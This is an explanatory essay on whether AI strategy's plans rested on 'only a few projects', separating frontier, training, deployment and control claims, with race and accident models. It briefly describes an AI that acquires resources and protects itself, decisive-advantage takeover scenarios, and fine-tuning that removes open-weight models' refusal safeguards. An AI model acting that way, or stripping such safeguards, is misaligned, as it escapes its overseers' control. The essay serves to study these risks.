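# What "Only a Few Projects" Meant in AI Strategy: Four Claims, the Plans That Needed Them and the Evidence

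## What strategists meant by "only a few projects"

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers could steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence towards a good outcome. It developed alongside AI safety, the technical work of making systems do what their designers intend. In the 2000s and early 2010s, many of its writers worked at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They wrote mostly about superintelligence, a machine that did not exist yet and would be far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The actor in their arguments was usually a "project", an organisation or part of one that tries to build advanced AI.

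Much of AI strategists' advice works only if few projects are at the front of the field, few can make a dangerous system, few can run one, and few would have to be persuaded or compelled. "Few-projects assumption" is a later label for this belief. Many authors left it implicit, so readers have to infer it from whom their scenarios include and omit, and some authors never held it.

### One team and its AI

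Much of the early picture of AI development came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In his design study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether "the creation of this mind" would benefit the world, a question about a single mind and the people who make it.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the strategic reasoning in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A small group can carry out a local strategy alone. A majoritarian strategy needs most of the relevant people, and works only if a lone defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, which he regarded as impossible. He leaned towards local strategies, partly because a hundred million dollars, though hard to raise, is much easier to get than a global political change. He also expected a "first-mover effect", in which the future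 depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself. If he was right, one team had to succeed once, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

None of this requires that only a few teams could build an AI. Yudkowsky expected rivals. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post from the same year, described researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) who justified their haste by pointing to "other projects that don't care at all about Friendly AI". One project mattered in his scheme because the first to succeed would determine the outcome for the rest, and having rivals shortened the time available. As a fallback, he thought it should be possible to switch to making most AIs friendly if AI turned out to improve without sharp jumps.

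MIRI's own plans followed the local strategy. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky observes that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". The rest of the plan was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems and to raise money to pay them.

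The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with much of this in a long exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later collected as a book. Both assumed that a project was a team with its own AI, but they differed over how far ahead one project could get. In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, a post of 5 December 2008, Hanson separated the worry about whether the new creatures would cooperate with their makers from the worry about how the winning project would treat the losers. His remedies for the second worry would suit any commercial rivals. Projects could merge, share information or buy shares in one another, and leaks and common standards would narrow the gaps between them even if nobody cooperated on purpose. Hanson expected the winner's advantage to be moderate in most races.

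Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, asked the question most directly in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), who summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, wrote that he asked whether a single project would get to "dictate the future" by winning a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for complete world domination. He was also more careful than most about what a project is. He noted that the people who work on a project may be a different and smaller group than the people who control it, though both groups still belonged to one project with one AI. A state that saw superintelligence coming might watch a small team or take it over, but it would have trouble finding a team that had set out to stay hidden.

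### Building, holding, using and bargaining

Used this way, the word covers four jobs: building the AI, keeping it or giving it away, deciding when and how to run it, and negotiating with rivals and governments. Strategy writers routinely gave all four to the same actor, usually without commenting on it.

Bostrom gave a clear example in his later paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, issued as a technical report in 2016 and published in *Global Policy* in 2017. He imagined a leading developer that has built a working AI but needs six more months to make it safe. If rivals are close behind, waiting may hand the lead to somebody less careful. The competitors could avoid this by all agreeing on restraint, but agreement gets harder as their number grows. Bostrom also suggested that global coordination might be easier with "fewer actors initially in possession of advanced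 AI capabilities and needing to coordinate". He seems to treat the need to coordinate as a consequence of possessing advanced AI.

A talk by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2017) offers a shorter example. He said that the heads of leading AI groups, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, were asking what voting rule to use for "control of our superintelligence once we build it". In that phrase, the group that builds the superintelligence also controls it. Dafoe likewise treated safety testing as a question of whether developers would have the time and incentive to test a system before deploying it. He also worried about countries, but a country in such a race plays the same role as a company, on a larger scale.

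The third example is mixed because it assumes few actors for one technology but raises the danger of many for another. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) described developers who abandon caution as they compete to reach superintelligence first. They also raised the possibility of favouring a path of development that gives "some actor" a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. This is the usual picture of a few developers, one of whom may come to dominate. In the same passage, however, they considered that superintelligence might make it possible to invent a doomsday device that is "cheap and easy to build". Almost anyone could then be dangerous, even if a single project had built the AI.

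People naturally treated the four jobs as one as long as they thought of an AI as a program that its programmers had written. On that view, the main thing to keep or share was source code. Bostrom lists source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as things a developer could be open about. A post on the same subject from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, gives research papers, data and source code as examples of technical information. Neither list includes the trained model. A reader of Grace's summary, who posted as Larks, did notice how easily an AI might be moved, and remarked that a country wanting to break away from a joint AI project might only need to "steal some thumb drives".

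Bostrom partly anticipated the later situation when he analyzed open development. He expected it to leave more actors able to use AI close to the state of the art. He noted that free software helps only people with the hardware and skill to use it, and he allowed that some parts of an advanced AI might be free while others, such as computing power, stayed in private hands. But his analysis did not include a system that is very expensive to make and almost free to copy.

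### Training, weights and inference

Engineers write only a small part of a modern AI system by hand. They set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and train it by having a program adjust the numbers until the network does its task well. Dafoe's talk gives the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The network started with no knowledge of Go, learned from human games to predict the next move, and then played against itself on the order of ten million times. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start in much the same way, but with text. The network predicts the next piece of a passage, and the program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Researchers measure the effort that goes into training as training compute,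 the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

The numbers that training produces are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release such models, adds that they capture what the model has learned. They are stored as a set of files. Anyone who has these files can run the model with a short program and enough computing power, without repeating the training or having the data used in it. Someone with the source code but not the weights would have to pay for the training again.

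Running the model is called inference. Each time a user types a question, chips use the model's weights to compute an answer. One answer costs very little compared with training, but the total cost grows with use, and a company that serves millions of people needs data centres full of chips for inference alone. A small group running one copy for itself needs far fewer chips, though even one copy of the biggest models requires expensive servers.

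Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A developer may use the model only internally. It can also offer outsiders access through a service, either a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. With such a service, the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can refuse a request, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model.

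The other route is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is open-weight, and one whose weights stay private is closed. An open-weight model need not be fully open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Open release lets people run and alter a model they could never have made themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight releases as irreversible. The filters that a developer placed around its own service are not included in the released files. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means retraining it a little on their own examples, and so remove its trained habits of refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to judge such a model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.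 The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that copies are also hard to trace, and urges developers to consider the choices they cannot revise before they train the model.

### One model, several sets of actors

The four jobs can be split among many parties, as a release from August 2025 shows. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that people could download them from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, or use them through Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI trained the models, Hugging Face distributes the files, and Microsoft runs copies for its customers. Other people run the models on their own machines, and nobody has a full list of them. A government that wanted to stop all use of gpt-oss could not do so through an agreement with OpenAI alone.

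Each step also requires different resources. Training a frontier model, one at or near the best capability of its time, takes a great deal of money, chips and skill. Holding a copy takes some disk space. Inference takes hardware in proportion to use, which the user can often rent, and using a model through a service takes an account. Knowing how many actors can manage one of these steps is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how many can manage another. The old picture still fits one kind of actor fairly well, the developer that trains a closed model, guards the weights and serves every user itself. Even then, a cloud company may own the machines, and a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training.

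Theorists still treat a development team as a single unit, which is enough for some questions. In *Why Open Source?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of an AI race, the players are "AI development teams" that can choose to open their AI models. A team that does so gains help and reputation from outsiders, while its competitors may gain from access to the model. This approach is sensible for studying why a team would publish a model, but a study of who could then do harm with it would also have to include the people who download it.

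Some people distinguished between who builds AI and who uses it well before language models made the distinction hard to ignore. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed a dissenting view to Grace's 2014 summary. He argued that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it to society at large, because a technology is more useful when its owners can deploy it more widely. Even in war, he said, technology tends to spread across large coalitions because of the gains from sharing it. Anyone who expected a single AI project to dominate therefore needed to explain why AI would be unusual. Christiano thought a jump in productivity sudden enough to make AI an exception was conceivable but unlikely.

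By 2020 Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, was questioning whether the number of actors able to build AGI would stay small. She asked whether people should worry more about a world in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She had the impression that there had been "more attention on incentives failures within a small number of actors", such as arms races. She offered this as an intuition, said she was unsure whether her scenario was neglected, and asked for feedback. She agreed with earlier writers that AGI development seemed much more likely to end in existential catastrophe if more than a small number of well-resourced actors could create it.

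## Four claims about numbers and how they come apart

Bergal asked how many people could build a dangerous AI. Earlier writers who spoke of "a few projects" were mostly counting the teams in the lead. Their claims are easier to compare if each is about a set of actors that someone could, in principle, list by name.

- The frontier claim is that only a few actors have a system within a stated number of months of the best one in existence. Call this set F.
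- The training claim is that only a few actors could train a system above a danger threshold X from their own resources. X is a fixed level of capability at which a system could do the harm in question. Call this set T.
- The deployment claim is that only a few actors could run or release such a system without anyone else's permission. Call this set R.
- The control claim is that the actors who matter are few enough and reachable enough for an agreement or a law to bind them. Any particular agreement reaches some actors and misses others. The residual actors are those in T or R whom it misses.

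### What goes into each count

The size of F depends on how one measures months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that tracks open-weight models, measures a model's lag from the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached the same score to the model's own release. By that rule, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4, which had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 still scored well below the best closed model of June 2026, Claude Fable 5, with 51 on the same index compared with 60.

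Small differences in score can move an actor in or out of F. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives 149.94 points on its capabilities index to Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 150.16 to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, both from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.00. GLM-5.1 scores just below GPT-5, so it is eight months behind. Qwen scores just above GPT-5, so it has to be compared with a later model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which reduces its lag to as little as five months. A six-month window would therefore include Alibaba and leave out Z.ai because of a 0.22-point difference, on an index whose margins of error span nearly ten points. The lag also depends on the type of skill measured. The best open-weight models trail by four months on Epoch AI's general index but by six to seven months in its cyber comparison.

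T and R depend on X, and each kind of harm has its own X. Developers already set such thresholds, but they often cannot tell whether a model has crossed one, so a developer may belong to T without knowing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's threshold for "High capability" is that a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level to GPT-5-Thinking as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had dangerous knowledge of weapons.

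Some writers put X much lower. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could do the harm itself, substantially help to build a system that does, or be modified to do either. More actors can reach that level, so T and R grow.

The terms "own resources" and "permission" also need definitions. An actor's own resources include whatever it can buy or rent on ordinary terms. A cloud company that rents out machines without asking what they are for does not count as giving permission, although a law could require it to ask.

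### The ordering

Suppose that every system inside the frontier window is above X. An actor in F that trained its own system has already shown that it belongs to T. An actor in T will hold the weights of whatever it trains, and should have hardware to spare for running it. By Peter Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, for training but only a few for inference. The members of T therefore belong to R as well. In symbols:

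F ⊆ T ⊆ R, and so |F| ≤ |T| ≤ |R|.

The deployment claim implies the training claim, which implies the frontier claim. If only five actors can run a dangerous system, at most five can train one and at most five are at the frontier.

The reverse inferences fail. A small F puts no limit on T, because the frontier keeps advancing while X stays fixed. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe a large investor reaching a "Capability X" first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually by an individual who can now afford it. By then the large investor has reached better capabilities, so the frontier is as exclusive as before.

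Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, quantify a version of this, using training compute instead of capability. They forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Their median forecast rises from 45 models at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, which implies about 22 new models above the threshold in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. The forecast number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute stays at 14 to 16. Because one company may release several models, these forecasts do not give the size of F or T, but they show how the yearly number of new models above a fixed threshold can more than double while the number close to the largest model barely changes.

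A small T doesn't limit R either, because anyone who obtains the weights can skip the training. Threshold-based rules tend to overlook this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the AI Act and the leading companies' safety frameworks set duties for developers as capability rises, but include little about who downstream may obtain that capability. However, R is smaller than the number of people who have the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which ranks possible misusers by technical skill, treats running a model on one's own machines as a sign of at least intermediate skill.

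### Where the ordering breaks

F lies inside T only if the frontier window is narrow enough. Kumar and Manning found that in 2023 eleven models came within a factor of ten of the largest one to date, but only four exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If X had been at 10^25, at least seven of the eleven would have counted as frontier models while falling below the danger threshold. Some of their developers could perhaps have trained a bigger model, but we could not have inferred that from their membership of F. Before anyone can reach X, F has members but T is empty, so the training claim is trivially true.

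A company may also reach the frontier by using someone else's model. It might fine-tune an open-weight model that is close to the best, or build its product on a rival's API. Its system then scores well enough for F, but the company could not have trained the underlying model, so it is not in T. If it relies on an API, it is not in R either, because the supplier can cut it off. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has warned that open weights can make it look as if many companies are competing while a few control most of the computing power and skilled people.

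The step from T to R can fail because a developer that can train a model may not be able to run enough copies of it. For example, it might rent a huge cluster for three months, train a model and return the machines. It would keep the weights but could run only a few copies. That may be enough to get help with designing a pathogen, but not for a harm that takes many thousands of copies at once, such as personal conversations with millions of voters. Anyone counting R therefore has to say how many copies the harm requires.

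### Binding the actors

Whether an agreement can bind the actors depends on more than their number. The United States and China are the main developers of AI and the two dominant powers, so Peter Barnett thinks a regime of restraint could plausibly start with an agreement between them, with each bringing in its allies. But with only two parties, each would still need to verify that the other was complying, and either might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A war between them would rule out even basic diplomacy. He does not think distrust rules out an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties.

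In the opposite case, many actors depend on one supplier. Pilz and colleagues note that a few cloud providers probably own a large fraction of all AI computing power. Such companies have occasionally cut off a customer, as Amazon's cloud division did with the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol. A government that regulated a few cloud companies could reach thousands of customers without negotiating with any of them. It could also regulate chip production, where a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, but this would cover only future chips, and those already sold are harder to find.

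How much an agreement achieves depends on what the residual actors can still do. Peter Barnett suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a handful of states that refuse to comply, unless they hold a great deal of untracked hardware. But if one use of a system above X would be a catastrophe, a single residual actor is too many. Yudkowsky saw this problem in any strategy that a lone defector can ruin. It may also be impossible to confirm that there are no residual actors, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

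Matthew Barnett (a different Barnett) made an earlier attempt to separate these matters in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024). He proposed three dimensions that he argued can vary independently: who develops the leading models, who provides AI services, and who decides what the AIs do. He used "control" to mean the everyday direction of AI systems, which millions of users share, whereas the control claim is about whether governments or developers can restrain other actors.

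A commenter on Matthew Barnett's post objected that his dimensions form a chain, because if either development or service provision is concentrated, the few companies involved can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected them to do so in a crisis. Barnett replied that a company that rents out its servers depends on its customers' money and may owe them legal duties, so it cannot simply take the machines back. He conceded that people might discover too late that control had been more concentrated than they thought. His reply reasonably describes normal business, but for a strategy meant to prevent a catastrophe, the commenter's test of who could stop whom is more useful. An API customer fails this test and is outside R, however freely it uses the model from day to day, while someone who has downloaded the weights passes.

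### Three assumptions that hid the difference

One number seemed to be enough for so long because the sets coincide if three further assumptions are true. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, called much the same beliefs the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which dangerous models are huge, expensive, closed and easy to spot.

One belief is that danger appears only at the frontier. If so, nobody outside F can train a system above X, and T shrinks to F. This is plausible for general-purpose models that have only just become dangerous, but becomes less so as training costs fall. It may never have been true of specialised tools. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar biological tools could play a crucial role in making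 weapons.

Another is that weights stay secret, which makes R equal to T. Kembery gave a commercial reason to expect this, writing that under the old paradigm, giving away the weights and design of a very expensive model would be "financial suicide", or at least a large gift to competitors. Several developers have released weights anyway, and theft would have the same effect.

The remaining assumption is that a government can find the capable actors and that they will negotiate or obey. Big data centres made finding them plausible, but Kembery expected this to become less plausible as people trained models on scattered computers or without reporting them. Even an actor that a government can find, such as a hostile state, might refuse to cooperate.

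If all three assumptions hold, the number of leading labs is also the number of trainers, possible users and parties to a future agreement. But each assumption can fail while the other two hold.

### Five imagined worlds

The worlds below are invented. Each has a six-month frontier window and one danger threshold X, and the last three columns describe a single agreement or law.

| World | At the frontier (F) | Able to train X (T) | Able to run X (R) | Agreement or law | Reaches | Misses |
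|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap training | 2 | 40 | 40 | Pact between the two leaders | 2 | 38 |
| Published weights | 3 | 3 | 50,000 | Pact among the three developers | 3 | 49,997 |
| Hostile states | 2 | 2 | 2 | None, because talks failed | 0 | 2 |
| Borrowed models | 12 | 2 | 2 | Law on both trainers | 2 | 0 |
| One cloud company | 5 | 60 | 60 | Law on the cloud company | 60 | 0 |

In the cheap-training world, the frontier claim holds and the training claim fails. Even if the two leaders agree to stop and keep their word, 38 other actors will still be able to make a system above X. The pact does not stop them, but it might be worthwhile if it holds back some worse capability that only the leaders are close to.

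The training claim holds in the world of published weights, where one of the three developers has put a model above X online. A pact among the three could prevent a stronger successor, but fifty thousand people and groups can run the existing model without further help from its developer.

In the world with two hostile states, the frontier, training and deployment claims are true and the control claim is false. Neither state will accept inspectors and no third party is strong enough to compel them, so this could be the hardest of the five worlds, although a strategist who knew only that there were two actors might think it the easiest.

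In the world of borrowed models, twelve companies sell systems close to the best but only two can train or run a system above X, which reverses the usual order of the numbers. The other ten serve their customers through those two companies' APIs. A law that bound the two would cover everyone able to train or run such a system, even though anyone who counted products would conclude that the field was too crowded to govern.

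In the last world, sixty firms can train and run a dangerous system, so neither the training claim nor the deployment claim holds. All sixty rent their machines from the same cloud company, so a law requiring that company to check what its customers are doing would cover all of them. But a firm that buys enough chips of its own to stop renting is no longer covered and becomes a residual actor. It may need very few chips if it has already trained its model and only wants to run it.

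## How the number of projects was thought to affect risk

Strategists have given several reasons for thinking that fewer projects would be safer, and the reasons concern different groups of people. The race argument is mostly about F, the actors at the frontier, because teams that could each finish first may push one another to cut corners. The accident argument is about T and R, the actors who can train or run a dangerous system. Any of them might have an accident with it, or decide alone to use it in a way that everyone else would have refused. The coverage argument is about the residual actors whom a plan for restraint misses. Such a plan has to cover enough of the capable actors, and how many is enough depends on how much harm the others can do.

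### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the race argument into a mathematical model in which n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

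A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The remaining variable, µ, measures the weight of skill relative to risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If µ is 5, teams can differ in skill by up to five points, so dropping precautions seldom changes the winner. If µ is well below 1, a weak team can overtake almost any rival by doing so.

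The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Their simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

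s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. While teams are taking any risk at all, doubling their number halves the level of safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, its equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by being less careful and overtaking it.

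Putting e = 0.5 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, as the authors expected. They wrote that the increase is strict when teams know nothing or know everything, but by their own formula the risk when teams know nothing stays at zero as long as µ is at least en. The exception is when knowledge is private and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams. The authors were more surprised by the effect of information. Teams are safest when they know nothing, and whether private or public knowledge is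 worse depends on µ and e.

They advised encouraging groups to merge and building trust among the rest. They thought splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. The model leaves out one drawback of merging, the loss of separate projects that can check one another's power.

"Racing to the Precipice" specifies in a footnote that only the winner's safety matters. The race ends with the first AI, and nobody in the model builds another. So n is the number of teams that might finish first, and even some of those make little difference. When capabilities are public, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams. A third team can raise the risk by landing between them, or lower it by taking a bigger lead than the previous leader had, but a team that everyone knows to be far behind changes nothing. In the cheap-training world of the previous section, where two labs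 lead and forty actors can train a dangerous system, n would be 2 as long as the other 38 had no hope of finishing first.

### What later race models add

The 2013 model was derived from assumptions and not fitted to data. Economists have since reached similar conclusions from different starting points. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and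 hope to be the one that wins".

The cutoff also affects whether a government should give firms more resources. Giving each firm more always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the cutoff. When there are few firms, they can put some of the extra resources into safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

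In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), two labs each put 11% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and chose the other inputs to fit it, so the direction of change is more informative than the levels. The probability rises much more between two and three labs than between three and four, partly because four labs in the model have almost no computing power left to divert.

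A small number of projects does not guarantee restraint, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop. It reports that both racing and going slowly are equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard, so the same two firms could end up doing either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar result for two players who must each develop either always safely or always unsafely. The number of players stays fixed, but their behaviour changes with the maximum risk from unsafe development. Both develop unsafely if that risk is below about 52% and safely if it is above about 92%, while either outcome is stable in between.

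Gan's model also separates race pressure from the danger that each additional lab brings. In the figures above, Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share and divides it among the labs, so adding a lab raises the risk only because everyone races harder. In an alternative version, each lab adds a hazard of its own. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. An additional lab can therefore increase the risk without making the others race harder.

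### Accidents that add up

Dewey's argument in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) is of this second type and does not depend on competition. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Dewey argued that if each AI project carries some risk of a takeoff that ends in existential catastrophe, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

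The arithmetic is simple if every project has the same yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe and the risks are independent. With n projects over t years, the chance of survival is (1 − p)^(nt). Taking p as 1% and t as ten years, purely for illustration, gives:

| Projects | Project-years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 74% |
| 30 | 300 | 5% |
| 300 | 3,000 | Less than one in a trillion |

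For 300 projects to be as safe as three, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The number of projects and the number of years have the same effect in this formula. Three projects that continue for a century also leave a 5% chance of survival. Keeping the number small therefore buys time but does not solve the problem, which is why Dewey looked for ways to end the risk period altogether. He found four classes of strategy that could plausibly do so:

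- International coordination, in which states agree to control the risk.
- A sovereign AI, meaning one that acts on its own in the world to pursue broad goals, and which would prevent further catastrophes.
- An AI-empowered project, whose members would use their AI's abilities to do the same.
- Some other decisive technological advantage.

Dewey also said that such strategies would have to work even if governments got involved, including by nationalising projects. They would have to allow for the work of controlling an AI on top of building it, and for the many projects that would be unable or unwilling to do that work. Careless latecomers are therefore central to his argument, but the race model leaves them out.

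Who counts toward n depends on how the accident happens. In slides for a talk called *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) described how somebody could accidentally misuse a very powerful system for inference and planning. The system then acquires resources and protects itself as a means to its goal, with global side effects. Dewey wrote that such an accident becomes likely "over many uses". On that account, even a single developer could be dangerous if its system were used often enough. At a risk of one in a billion per use, a billion uses would leave a 37% chance of survival.

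If accidents happen during training, by contrast, n is the number of actors in T who are actually training such systems. If they happen in use, n includes everyone in R who runs one, as well as customers who use it through a developer's service. In the previous section's scenario of published weights, three developers could train a dangerous model and fifty thousand people and groups could run it. An estimate of n = 3 would then be correct for training accidents but too low by a factor of more than ten thousand for accidents in use.

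### How independent are the risks?

The formula overstates how much the number of projects matters if projects tend to be safe or unsafe together. Suppose they all use the same method, which has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of giving each project a 10% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. The average yearly risk per project is still 1%, but the chance of surviving ten years is now about 90% with three, thirty or three hundred projects. This is because even three projects would probably cause a catastrophe in that time if the method is dangerous, and no number of projects would if it is harmless.

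AI developers read the same research and use similar techniques. This similarity may increase the pressure to race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to deploy too early as their technologies become more correlated. Similarity between projects could therefore weaken the argument that each extra project adds another chance of an accident, while strengthening the argument that rivalry increases risk.

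The same paper finds that a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. Such learning undermines the formula's assumption that p is constant. If thirty projects each start with a 1% yearly risk and the risk halves every year, their chance of surviving the decade is about 55%, compared with 5% if the risk stays constant, and it hardly falls afterwards. The chance of survival keeps falling exponentially only if some level of risk remains that experience cannot remove. Learning from the relevant accident may also be impossible if the first one is the catastrophe.

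Differences between projects have the opposite effect. Suppose three careful leaders each cut their yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% while 27 other projects stay at 1%. The chance of surviving ten years rises only from about 5% to about 6%. A leading lab's safety work does little to reduce the total risk unless other projects adopt its methods or its system can protect people from theirs.

Dewey's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the table suggests. More actors mean more risk when some of the danger is specific to each actor, such as poor security, an unusual experiment or a reckless manager. The size of the increase depends on how much of the danger the actors share, which no one had measured because the systems did not yet exist.

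### Leaving the decision to the least cautious

Additional actors can also add risk through their decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and assumes that all the members want what is best for the world. If each acts on their own judgment, the action will be taken more often than is good, because only one member has to be optimistic enough to take it.

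If publishing a model would do more harm than good, the chance that someone publishes it anyway rises with the number of groups that hold its weights, even if none of them is selfish or in a hurry. If each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is a good idea, the chance that at least one publishes is 14% with three groups and 79% with thirty. With three hundred groups, publication is nearly certain.

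Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with a comparison to auctions. The winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so may have paid too much. Similarly, the person who takes a risky step is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this to AI development and suggests that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

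The relevant number here is how many people can act without permission. Anyone who holds a model's weights can publish them, including a thief. A customer who uses the model through an API may be just as mistaken about the value of publishing it, but doesn't have the weights. Once one group has published them, everyone who downloads the model can decide how to use it, so the relevant number may jump from three to fifty thousand.

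Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Critics have objected that the curse depends on a particular kind of mistake. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common idea that it impairs collective action for agents of every kind, and is right that people can allow for their own fallibility. Someone who notices that twenty other groups could have published a model but didn't has a reason to reconsider publishing it. This helps only if people know who else had the option, and a group in a secret project may not.

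A different objection is that acting alone has often been good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the original authors conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious problem for a general rule against acting alone. It is less serious for the case that worried AI strategists, because the benefits of dissent can outweigh its mistakes only if society survives them.

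### How many people a strategy has to cover

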